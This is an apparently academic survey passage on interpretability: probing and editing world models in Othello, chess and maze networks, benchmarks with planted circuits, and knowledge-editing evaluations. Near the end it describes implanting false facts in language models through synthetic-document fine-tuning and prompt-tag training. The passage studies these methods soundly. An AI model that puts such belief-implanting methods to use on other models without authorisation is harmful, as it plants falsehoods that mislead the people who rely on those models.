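The effect is specific to the pattern but far from complete. In about 71% of cases, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, so other parts of the network must also support it. The contrast is about twofold for the average fall, but tenfold for the strictest measure when the 12 squares next to the centre are left out.

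These rules operate alongside the board representation. A neuron that detects a diagonal pattern needs information about the discs on that diagonal, and editing the board representation changes the predicted moves as the rules of Othello require. The simplest interpretation is that early local rules compute the board state and later ones use it to find legal moves.

The end of the game provides better evidence that the network can find legal moves without first computing the full board. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found all the correct moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. This held even when they required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only those that make the moves legal. A shortcut might work well late in the game because an empty square is then more likely to be a legal move. Yet editing the network's representation of the board still reduced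 the average errors from 1.99 to 0.11 in late-game positions. The network probably uses both routes, which fits the view of Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, that simple heuristics and more principled mechanisms coexist in the same model.

Cao and colleagues have since found that linear probes can distinguish three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, trapping no pieces, and making a move that only the other player could make. They did not edit the network along the probes' directions. The third kind would be a good one to test, because editing along its direction should make the opponent's legal moves likely, and the rules determine exactly which moves those are.

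### One network with two sets of rules

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on mixtures of Othello and altered versions of it. In one variant, NoMidFlip, a player who traps a line of discs changes the colour of only the two at its ends. The same sequence of moves can therefore lead to different boards in Othello and NoMidFlip, each with its own legal moves.

The correct prediction is still exact. For a list of moves $s$ that is legal in both games, $g_1$ and $g_2$, the probability of move $x$ should be

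$$P(x\mid s)=P(g_1\mid s)\frac{\mathbb{1}[x\in V_1]}{|V_1|}+P(g_2\mid s)\frac{\mathbb{1}[x\in V_2]}{|V_2|},$$

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the sets of legal moves, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the move is in the set and 0 otherwise. If both games are equally likely and ordinary Othello allows ten moves, a move that is legal only there should have a probability of 0.5/10, or 5%.

The network uses much the same board representation for both games. Directions from a probe trained on one game edited the board representation in the other nearly as well as directions from a probe trained on that other game. Chawla and colleagues traced how the network separates the games where they differ to a short path through layers 4 and 5. They changed the activations along this path and measured how the network divided its probability between moves legal only in ordinary Othello and moves legal only in NoMidFlip.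 The share for ordinary Othello was 0.48 without an edit. Steering towards ordinary Othello raised it to 0.68, and steering towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 0.01. A complete switch would give 1 and 0, so only the second edit came close. Steering a different attention head in layer 5 had no effect.

Removing the path lowered the total probability of legal moves only slightly, from 0.999 to 0.964, but it raised the probability of moves legal only in the wrong game about a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115. A test that averaged over all moves would have made the path look almost irrelevant.

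### Removing a chess piece

Random Othello games are very artificial data. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, instead used 16 million chess games between people, which the network read one character at a time. A linear probe on the larger of two networks, which had 16 layers, correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 75% for a probe on an untrained copy.

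In 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the direction representing it (for example "my pawn on C2") from the activations. The list of moves given to the network stayed the same. Karvonen then sampled five moves from the network and checked whether they were legal with and without the piece.

| 16-layer network | Moves legal on the original board | Moves legal with the piece removed |
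|---|---|---|
| Without the edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| With the edit | 85.4% | 92.0% |

The edit did more than stop the network from moving that piece; it also changed what the other pieces could do. The difference between 92.0% and 85.4% implies that at least 6.6% of the moves were legal only because the piece was gone, as when a queen moves to the square where the pawn stood. Merely stopping the network from moving the piece would also raise the last column, but it would not explain these moves.

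The edit was less precise than those in Othello. About 8% of the moves were illegal on the new board, and in one example the probe's output for the other pawns became less distinct. The test is also easier in one respect, because it checks only whether the sampled moves are legal, not whether the network now allows every legal move.

Using human games also leaves part of the network's behavior without a known reference, because the rules of chess determine which moves are legal but not how often a person would choose each one. Karvonen also found a direction in the network's activations for the players' skill. Adding it raised the network's win rate against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves, but only from 69.6% to 72.3% in ordinary games. These increases show that the direction affects the quality of play, but the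 rules don't determine how large either increase should have been.

### Adding and removing connections in a maze

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained networks on mazes written as text, for which the reference response is a path. Each text lists the pairs of neighbouring cells that are connected, then the start, the target and the shortest route. The researchers studied two networks, Stan and Terry, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes and differed mainly in how they encoded token positions.

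The network's first layer gathers information about each maze connection at the semicolon that follows it in the text. Spies and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find features for individual connections at these semicolons. They then switched a feature on or off and checked whether the network's route was correct for a maze with that connection added or removed.

Adding connections generally worked better than removing them. Spies and colleagues suggest that the networks rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. But the text still contains the removed connection, so later layers might recover it, much as Othello-GPT restored the edited disc. Preventing later layers from reading that part of the text would help distinguish these explanations.

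Every removal failed for Stan because these tests started from a maze with one extra connection, and Stan couldn't handle a text that long even before the edit. Yet when the researchers added a connection through the activations, leaving the text at its usual length, Stan responded correctly in 35% of cases. Part of the network's maze-solving ability therefore extends to mazes that it can't process as text, which an experiment on inputs alone would not have shown.

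### A probe that might do the computing itself

A program also has an exact state after every instruction. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a model with 350 million parameters to write short programs that move a robot around a grid. Each training text contained five pairs of starting and final grids, followed by a program that turns each starting grid into its final grid, but none of the intermediate grids. The trained model wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time.

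Jin and Rinard trained probes on the model's activations to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle after each instruction. The best probe averaged 82.3% accuracy, and a linear one reached 63.2%. However, the activations might record only the starting grids and the instructions, and the probe might calculate the robot's state from those. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare this problem to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough decoder might recover the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't mean the pond represents it.

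The control gives the instructions different meanings. For example, if "turn left" and "turn right" are swapped, a robot that starts facing north and follows "move, turn left, move" finishes one square north and one square east of its start instead of one square north and one square west. Jin and Rinard kept the model and its activations the same but trained new probes to read the states that the alternative meanings would produce. If the activations held only a record of the instructions, probes should read the states about equally well under either set of meanings. The new probes were less accurate, which suggests that the model had already partly computed the states using the real meanings.

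This argument holds only if the alternative meanings are no harder to compute than the real ones. The control also doesn't show that the model uses the robot's state to choose its next instruction, because the experiment never changes an activation. A direct test would edit the robot's direction in the model's activations. If the robot faces east and has to finish two squares to the east, the program should continue with "move, move". After an edit that changes the direction to north, the correct continuation becomes "turn right, move, move". The model works from five pairs of grids at once, so the edit would have to make a consistent change in all five.

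### Places and dates in large language models

Large language models also seem to represent some facts that have exact values. Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2023 that these models represent space and time. Chawla and colleagues cite this finding as comparable to the board representations in Othello and chess models. An experimenter could intervene on such a representation as on a board square, by pushing the model's activation for a city along a direction that encodes longitude.

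Only some of the consequences of changing a city's location are known. Moving Paris 15 degrees east would put it near the border between the Czech Republic and Slovakia. Geometry determines its new distance from Madrid, and the sun would reach its highest point an hour earlier. But no rule determines whether the people there should still speak French, or whether the Eiffel Tower moves too. If the model continued to call Paris the capital of France, this could mean that the edit had failed, or that the model stores a city's country separately from its coordinates. Similarly, moving an event by ten years changes how long ago it happened by ten years, but no rule determines how later history would change.

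For a fair test, the experimenter should therefore use only questions with calculable answers and state the expected numbers beforehand. After an intervention on longitude, the experimenter could ask for distances to several cities and check whether they all fit the same new location. This is much stricter than checking that one answer moved in the right direction, but there would still be nothing to check most of the model's possible output against.

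Beckmann and Queloz describe the best-known edit involving a place. Anthropic researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures. When they held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described its own physical form as the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the feature plays a causal role and doesn't merely accompany mentions of the bridge, which is convincing. But nobody could have calculated the right answer for a feature at ten times its maximum, so there is no equivalent of the error count in the Othello experiments. The swap from Texas to California in Claude 3.5 Haiku was easier to judge, because the new state has a known capital.

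### Whether small models are representative

The case for learning from these small networks is fairly good. They are transformers that learn by predicting the next token, as large language models do. Chawla and colleagues report that other researchers have reproduced the Othello finding with different architectures and training setups, and Karvonen's result shows that the finding doesn't depend on random games. The experiments also show that a network trained only to predict text can form and use a representation of a state it never sees, which some critics of language models had doubted.

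The data in these experiments are unusually favourable. Every token in an Othello game is a move, the moves determine the board, and millions of random games cover the possibilities far more evenly than ordinary writing covers the world. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that real text involves many implicit systems of rules. A network with 25 million parameters and only one game to learn is also under little pressure to compress what it learns, whereas a large model has to fit a vast number of subjects into its parameters.

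The Othello evidence is weaker for models trained on championship games. Li and colleagues trained one on about 112,000 such games. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the best probe misread 9.4% of the board's squares. Karvonen reports that attempts to edit its internal board worked poorly. According to Cao and colleagues, Vafa and colleagues found that a network trained on championship games can predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that leads to the same board. The network trained on random games did not have this fault.

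Karvonen suspected that the championship version of Othello-GPT had too few training games, and the success with 16 million chess games supports this, though chess and Othello differ in many other ways. Training Othello-GPT on 112,000 random games would show more directly whether the problem is the amount of data or the narrow range of positions that experts reach. The answer matters for large models because their training text is enormous overall but may include relatively little about any particular situation. They could have a reliable internal state for common subjects and only loose associations for rare ones, so a successful edit in one subject is weak evidence about another.

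## Testing intervention methods on networks with a known mechanism

When a researcher edits Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, the rules of Othello determine which moves should become legal, but not which attention heads or neurons should compute them. Two networks could give identical answers using different parts. To check whether a method finds the right parts, researchers need a network whose mechanism they already know. One way to get such a network is to write its weights directly instead of training it.

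### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler from Google DeepMind that turns a program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation applied to each token separately becomes a feed-forward block, and one that moves information between tokens becomes an attention head.

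One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". It marks each token $t_j$ with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 otherwise, then averages the marks up to the current position $i$:

$$m_j = \mathbb{1}[t_j = \text{x}],\qquad f_i = \frac1i\sum_{j\le i} m_j.$$

For the text "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the fractions are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Tracr represents the program as a graph, lists the values each variable can take, translates each operation into a block and assigns the blocks to layers. It then gives every variable its own dimensions in the running vector and writes out the weight matrices. Here, 12 of the running vector's 14 numbers hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction, so the question of where the network stores the fraction has exactly one right answer.

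Compiled networks differ from ordinarily trained ones in that most of their weights are zero and no two variables share a dimension. Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by compressing the running vector into fewer dimensions. A compressed sorting network was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. The original used a separate dimension for each position a token could move to, while the compressed network seemed to store the position as a single number. The compiler's labels therefore no longer described the network exactly.

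### Training a network around a planted circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead train 86 small networks by gradient descent while forcing each to keep a known circuit, a set of parts and connections that performs a task. Compiled programs supplied 85 of the circuits. The other is a simplified version of the circuit found in GPT-2 Small for identifying the indirect object of a sentence.

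Gupta and colleagues assign each step of the program to a part of the new network. During training, they make the same interchange intervention in the program and the network, and penalise any difference between the outputs. Unassigned parts can still affect the output, however. Suppose the program computes $3x+2$, the assigned part contributes $3x+2$, and two unassigned parts contribute $x$ and $-x$. The unassigned parts cancel, so the output is always right, even after swapping in the assigned part's value from another run. But if $x=1$ and we replace the first unassigned part's value with its value from a run with $x=4$, the output rises from 5 to 8. The researchers therefore swap the unassigned parts' values too, and penalise any change in the output. They trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of swap gave the right output every time on held-out data.

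The weights of these networks look much more like those of ordinary networks. The circuits also held up under an intervention that training had not used. When the researchers replaced activations with their averages, only parts inside the circuits affected the output. When they set activations to zero, some parts outside the circuits also affected it, so the planted circuits may not be entirely correct, although many researchers consider this intervention unreliable. Planting a circuit can also fail. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applies the same training to 30 more programs and keeps only the 8 networks that passed its check.

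Gupta and colleagues compared five automated methods on the 16 main networks. One of them, ACDC, removes connections one at a time and discards those that matter little. Edge attribution patching (EAP) saves time by estimating the effect of every patch from a gradient,

$$\Delta m \approx (a'-a)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a},$$

where $a$ is the original activation, $a'$ its replacement and $m$ the measure of success. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between two runs.

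ACDC and the refined version of EAP did best, with no significant difference between them. ACDC also clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which parts to keep. Knowing the mechanism therefore helped distinguish two methods that an earlier comparison, mostly on circuits people had found by hand, had not separated.

Plain EAP did poorly, but the benchmark itself may be part of the reason. The networks with planted circuits had very small gradients, possibly because the researchers had trained them to perfect scores. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on these simple networks won't be faithful on large ones. That seems too strong if the way they planted the circuits can cause the failure.

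### Planted and natural circuits in one benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), scores methods on one planted network and four natural models. The planted network performs the John and Mary task, and each method ranks its connections by importance. The method's score, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

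Nobody knows the right circuit in the natural models, so there the benchmark measures behaviour. It keeps the top-ranked fraction $k$ of connections, patches the rest from another prompt, and calculates the faithfulness

$$f(k)=\frac{m(C_k)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $C_k$ the circuit, $N$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with everything patched. A perfect circuit has $f=1$. The error is the average distance from 1 over all sizes, $\int_0^1|1-f(k)|\,dk$. The table shows the errors on the John and Mary task.

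| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | Error on GPT-2 Small | Error on Qwen 2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each connection exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP with average activations as replacements | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP, integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
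| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The method that best recovered the planted circuit was also among the best on the natural models, which is some evidence that the planted test is useful. But information flow routes, a method that keeps a connection when the sender's output resembles the receiver's input, recovered the planted circuit as well as one of the strongest methods did. On the same task, it did worse than a random ranking in Gemma 2 2B (0.75 against 0.69, where lower is better) and Llama 3.1 8B (0.83 against 0.74).

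Exact patching shows the opposite pattern, with the lowest error on GPT-2 but a ranking that places the planted circuit's connections below the others. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, and that patching connections one at a time may not predict the effect of patching many together. Reversing the ranking would give 0.72, so the scores contain information about the circuit, and the problem could be how the ranking treats negative effects.

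Small differences between the planted scores mean little, because all the scores come from a single network and even the random ranking was 0.06 away from chance. Plain EAP had done badly on Gupta and colleagues' 16 networks but did about as well here as one of its refined versions, so a method's success can depend on which planted network researchers choose.

A low error on GPT-2 doesn't mean a method found the whole circuit either. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that no combination of method and metric recovers the full published circuit for this task, though that circuit, unlike a planted one, isn't known to be correct.

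Later work has mostly improved the scores on natural models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight circuit-finding methods entered by three teams. Several methods matched or beat the lowest earlier errors, but none has a score on the planted circuit, so it is unclear whether they are better at finding the right parts or only at reproducing the output.

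The planted networks may also make circuits too easy to find. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) recovers circuits without any interventions, by recording activations and using regression to predict later ones from a few earlier ones. On InterpBench, this matched the accuracy of EAP and its refined version. The order of the layers gives the direction of every connection, which removes one of the usual obstacles to inferring causes from correlations. Gupta and colleagues also note that their training makes the parts outside the circuit constant across the task's inputs. A constant can't correlate with anything, so regression would exclude those parts automatically. Nearly everything varies in a natural model, so finding a circuit by regression would be much harder there.

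### Looking for a variable that may not exist

The benchmark's other track tests how well methods can find where a model stores a particular variable. For example, a person adding 17 and 25 carries a 1 because the units sum to 12, but adding 30 and 47 requires no carry. If a model adds in this way, copying its carry from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer. The table shows scores averaged over the layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

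| What the method swaps | Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | Country of a city | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from distributed alignment search (DAS) | 74% | 58% | 54% |
| Selected neurons | 69% | 53% | 47% |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 55% | 50% | 38% |
| The whole activation | 47% | 47% | 35% |

Across the benchmark, sparse autoencoder features were no better than ordinary neurons, even though the same procedure selected both. DAS did best, but it has the advantage of learning its directions from the answers that the hypothesis predicts.

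The carry may have scored low because the methods missed the variable or because Llama does not add by carrying. Mueller and colleagues accept both possibilities, and also suggest that the model might store the carry non-linearly. Running the methods on a network built to add by carrying would show whether they can find such a variable.

One team in the 2025 shared task raised the scores on this track by using non-linear transformations. Without the random-weights control that Sutter and colleagues applied to Pythia, these gains shouldn't be taken as evidence of better localisation.

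### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Most circuit research on natural models relies on faithfulness, so it matters whether the more faithful of two circuits is the better one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), using ten InterpBench networks and four tasks in natural models. They swapped some parts of each known or published circuit for others to produce many circuits of the same size. They then compared each circuit's faithfulness, measured here as how closely its output probabilities match the full model's, with how often it gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts.

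When they filled in the missing signals from other prompts, the worse of two altered circuits had the higher faithfulness score in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the task. When they used zeros, faithfulness was sometimes worse than chance at identifying the better circuit. In one InterpBench task, the altered circuit scored higher than the planted one in 72% of comparisons. In those cases it matched 61 percentage points fewer answers on average than the planted circuit. Among circuits that four automated methods had found in the natural models, the worse circuit scored higher in 13% to 24% of pairs, even with signals from other prompts.

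Geng and colleagues think the replaced signals cause the problem. The parts that remain in the circuit receive unusual inputs, and a circuit can score well by handling those inputs. To test this, they restored some of the full model's signals in 100 persistent cases, which reversed the wrong preference in 96.

The results with zeros are convincing, but the others are harder to interpret. Matching answers and matching probabilities are different aims, so some disagreement is harmless. The answer test also replaces the rest of the network. Neither measurement shows which parts are right. For the InterpBench networks, counting the planted connections in each circuit would be more direct.

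### Networks trained to be readable

Another approach lets a network learn its mechanism through ordinary training but makes that mechanism easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest set of parts that can still perform the task when every other part is fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same training loss.

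One circuit closes a string of text with the matching quotation mark. An early layer detects the opening mark and records whether it is single or double, and a later attention head finds that mark and copies its type. The circuit's diagram has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

The researchers ran a more demanding test with another circuit, which determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, so two open brackets give 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40. They predicted that the full model would therefore fail to close long nested lists properly, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is better evidence than a small circuit with a good score, because the researchers had not used these inputs to find the circuit.

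The search is less trustworthy. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced the main result on simple stories, then ran the search on a nonsense task in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate, although the model had no reason to have learned this rule. For the sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", the circuit needed about 10 nodes.

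In another of Drori's tasks, the right pronoun matched the gender of the first of two names. The two names always had opposite genders in the examples used for the search, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many of the circuits did this and failed completely when both names had the same gender. The full model still got 81% of those cases right. As in the two-variable example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, the data could not distinguish between the two rules.

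Drori set the unused parts to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to averages. Drori accepts that using averages may give more faithful circuits. The criticism also applies more to the search than to the sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, which isn't true of ordinary models.

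*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits the number of active neurons instead of the weights. Each feed-forward layer of its small story-writing model has 8,192 neurons, of which only 8 are active at a time. The layer's output is then a sum of 8 known vectors, which a sparse autoencoder should recover. The paper compares a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs the layer's output from itself, with a transcoder, which predicts the output from the layer's input. The average cosine similarity between each true vector and the closest learned one was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder.

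Random vectors would score about 0.24, because each true vector has 8,192 chances of a match in only 256 dimensions. Both methods scored higher than that, so they recovered something real. But neither came close to 1, even though the researchers had given them the correct numbers of total and active features, which nobody knows for a natural model.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy network with a known mechanism to test a transcoder that spans several layers. The transcoder matched the network's behaviour but replaced multi-step computations with sums of one-step ones. Anthropic's researchers used this kind of transcoder to trace how Claude gets from Dallas to Austin. Such a bias would tend to hide intermediate steps, so it can't easily explain why they found Texas as one, but it might explain part of the shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin.

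### Calibration in fluids and in language models

Chen and colleagues followed a similar plan when they scored four networks against a convection simulator's adjoint before studying El Niño, for which they had no adjoint. However, their gradients described the networks accurately, so mismatches with the adjoint showed errors in the networks. With a planted network, the mechanism is right by construction, and a mismatch is mostly evidence of a fault in the method.

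Researchers can still use the convection study to calibrate the checks they rely on when they have no adjoint. All four networks passed the finite-perturbation check, so it did not separate good gradients from poor ones. A check on the total heat carried by the fluid was more informative. The Swin Transformer forecast the whole field better than AFNO, but its error in heat transport eventually grew larger than AFNO's, and its gradients were worse. This comparison covers only one pair of networks, but heat transport is easy to calculate without an adjoint.

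With both approaches, a method or network may pass on the simple system and fail on the natural one, as information flow routes did on the John and Mary task. Nobody has documented such a case for the convection networks, because nobody has scored the same designs against an adjoint of the full atmosphere. The risk is still considerable, since the simulated fluid has two dimensions and no rain, and the networks were given its complete state. The planted networks differ at least as much from language models, because each performs one task, whereas a language model uses the same parts for many.

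Weather researchers could narrow the gap by adding moisture and a third dimension to the simulator and its adjoint. For language models, Gupta and colleagues suggest planting many circuits in one network, and Gao and colleagues propose a series of sparse models with abilities up to GPT-3's. The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Planting two circuits that share an attention head would take very little computation, and would test whether the methods that work on one circuit can still separate two.

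## Weather-model tests applied to language models

A planted circuit gives researchers a known answer about the inside of a network, whereas most weather tests have a known answer about the output. A few kinds of text also allow outputs to be checked against a known answer. For example, a street map determines which turns are legal, and a code interpreter determines the value of every variable in a program. The table pairs six weather tests with their closest language-model counterparts and shows which counterparts researchers have run and which are only proposals.

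| Weather test | Language-model counterpart | Source of the right answer | Status | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local disturbance with a known response | Change one fact or one line of a program and check what follows | Knowledge base, code interpreter | Run for facts, proposed for programs | Consequences can depend on things the text leaves out |
| Sweep of perturbation sizes | Force more and more detours on a model that gives directions, or raise a number in steps | Street map, arithmetic | Run for detours, proposed for numbers | Most changes of wording have no size |
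| Several criteria fixed in advance | List the facts that must change and those that must not | Hand-written rules | Run | Some rules hold only usually |
| Gradients checked against finite changes | Use gradients to predict how an edit affects other facts | The model's own response | Run, with mixed results | Real edits are large, and no text lies between two words |
| Perturbation moved to another model | Find a misleading change with one model, then try it on a second | Code interpreter | Proposed | Models share training text, so they may share errors |
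| Balance among output variables | Check that separate answers fit one map or one law | Street map, physics | Run | Answers can agree with each other and all be wrong |

### Changing one line of a program

A short program is the simplest case.

```
a = 3
b = a + 2
c = 10
d = b * c
e = c - 4
f = b % 2
```

The last line sets `f` to the remainder from dividing `b` by 2. Suppose we change the first line to `a = 5` and ask a model for each of the other values in a separate run, so that it can't build on its earlier answers. The last column shows an imaginary model's answers.

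| Variable | Before the change | After the change | Requirement | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `b` | 5 | 7 | Must change | 7 |
| `c` | 10 | 10 | Must stay | 10 |
| `d` | 50 | 70 | Must change | 50 |
| `e` | 6 | 6 | Must stay | 6 |
| `f` | 1 | 1 | Must stay | 0 |

This model correctly changes one of the two values that should change and keeps two of the three that should stay the same. It updates `b` but not `d`, which is one step further from `a`. The error in `f` is subtler because `f` does depend on `a`, but 5 and 7 are both odd, so the remainder stays at 1.

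The two scores have to stay separate because a model that ignored the edit would get three of the five values right but miss both changes. The size of a change matters too, since an answer of 60 for `d` has moved in the right direction but is still wrong. The answers must also satisfy `d = b * c`, much as the wind in a forecast has to balance the pressure. Here the answers are inconsistent because 7 × 10 isn't 50. Answers of 8 and 80 would pass this check, but both would be wrong.

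A sweep would raise `a` one unit at a time, much as Hakim and Masanam varied the strength of a tropical low. With each step, `d` should rise by 10 and `f` should switch between 1 and 0. A model that had learned only that bigger inputs give bigger outputs might do passably on `d` but would fail on `f`.

For the transfer test, a researcher could search for the one-line changes that most often mislead one language model and then test them on another. Weather researchers did something similar when they used FuXi to find cyclone perturbations and then ran them in a physics-based model. The language-model test is easier to judge because running the interpreter gives the correct answer, so two models that agree on a wrong answer still fail.

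Current models would almost certainly pass a test with six-line programs, so a useful test needs long programs with loops and conditions. It also needs to specify whether the model may run code or write out its steps, because a model that can run the code only has to report the interpreter's answer, and one that writes out every step relies partly on its own notes.

The same program would also suit an interchange intervention. If some activation holds the value of `b`, copying it from the `a = 5` run into the `a = 3` run should change `d` to 70 and leave `e` at 6.

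### Consequences of an edited fact

Researchers have mostly changed facts about the world instead. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) sets out six criteria for what should happen after an edit. In its main example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new brother called Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | Question about | Right answer after the edit |
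|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's siblings | Now include Prince |
| Composition with a fact about the new brother | Professions of Prince's siblings | Now include Carminowe's |
| Composition with a fact about something else | Siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) | Now include Carminowe |
| Aliases | Siblings of Prince under his full name | Now include Carminowe |
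| Preservation | Prince's sister Tyka Nelson | Still his sister |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother | Unchanged |

The correct answers come from Wikidata, a public database, combined with rules the researchers wrote by hand for 54 types of relation. They edited several models with three methods, including ROME. Accuracy averaged only 38% to 66%, even though they counted only edits that had taken hold and questions the model had answered correctly before the edit.

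Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked best, beating ROME by 29 percentage points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The model could therefore often work out what a new fact implied, and the editing methods are probably responsible for much of the failure. At least 68% of the failures that the researchers examined were new errors or answers such as "unknown", which suggests that those edits had disturbed the related facts without correcting them. The rest were the old answer.

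Later work found similar problems. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that performance falls as the number of logical steps from the edited fact grows. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) extracted rules from a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, instead of writing them by hand. They report a gap of up to 24% between edited facts and the facts that follow from them. This is weak evidence about current models, because the team edited versions of GPT-2, and ROME's word-overlap score was at most 16 out of 100 even on the edited facts.

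Their rules are also less reliable than an interpreter. One rule assumes that married people have the same citizenship, which is common but not necessary, so a model could be marked wrong for a reasonable answer. Cohen and colleagues have a milder version of this problem, because they expect the footballer Lionel Messi's country of residence to change with his team, which is likely but doesn't follow logically. They also acknowledge that it is unclear how to determine automatically which distant facts an edit should affect.

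Scoring only the successful edits makes methods hard to compare, because each method succeeds on different facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the six criteria to newer models and warns about this problem. Its scores cover from 18 to 99 edits, depending on the model and method.

### False premises and who judges the answer

Some false facts have far more consequences than a new brother. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 such false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

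If gravity followed an inverse-cube law, the effect on the length of a year would depend on what else stayed the same. If the Sun's pull on the Earth kept its present strength, the Earth's year would still be 365 days, but the pull on Jupiter, which is 5.2 times as far from the Sun, would be 5.2 times weaker than it is now. A circular orbit at Jupiter's distance would then take 27 years instead of 12. If the pull on Jupiter stayed the same instead, Jupiter's year wouldn't change and the Earth's would shrink to 160 days. Slocum and colleagues reduce such ambiguity by writing several paragraphs about a world in which the false fact is true.

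Researchers compared three ways of implanting a fact in a language model: a persuasive prompt, direct editing of the parameters, and fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents that assume the fact. Prompting and fine-tuning also changed the model's answers to questions several reasoning steps away from the fact, but direct editing mostly failed to. Even fine-tuned models could be inconsistent. One used an implanted inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, but called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

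A second language model judged whether each answer better fitted the false fact or the true one. This tests the direction of the response but not its size. If bakeries bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, a model's estimate of their maintenance costs should probably rise, but nobody has calculated by how much.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, fine-tuned one model, Qwen3-8B, to accept any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. On simple questions about facts not seen in training, its success rate was 86% after training on 10,000 facts, compared with 9% for the original model. The 9% figure understates how often the original model could reason from a premise, because an answer counted as a failure if it mentioned that the fact came from the prompt, and the original model nearly always mentioned this when it followed the fact. That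 rule suits the researchers' aim of making a model treat the fact as its own knowledge, but a test of whether a model can work out a fact's consequences should score only the conclusion.

Their judge was also a language model. A proof checker could replace the judge for mathematical premises. If $n$ is even, then $n^2$ is divisible by 4 and $n^2+n$ is even. Changing the premise to "$n$ is odd" makes the first conclusion false, since $n^2$ then leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, but the second remains true. The model being tested would have to give a formal proof of each answer for the proof checker to verify. A rejected proof would count against the model, though it wouldn't show that the statement was false.

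### Predicting the spread of an edit from gradients

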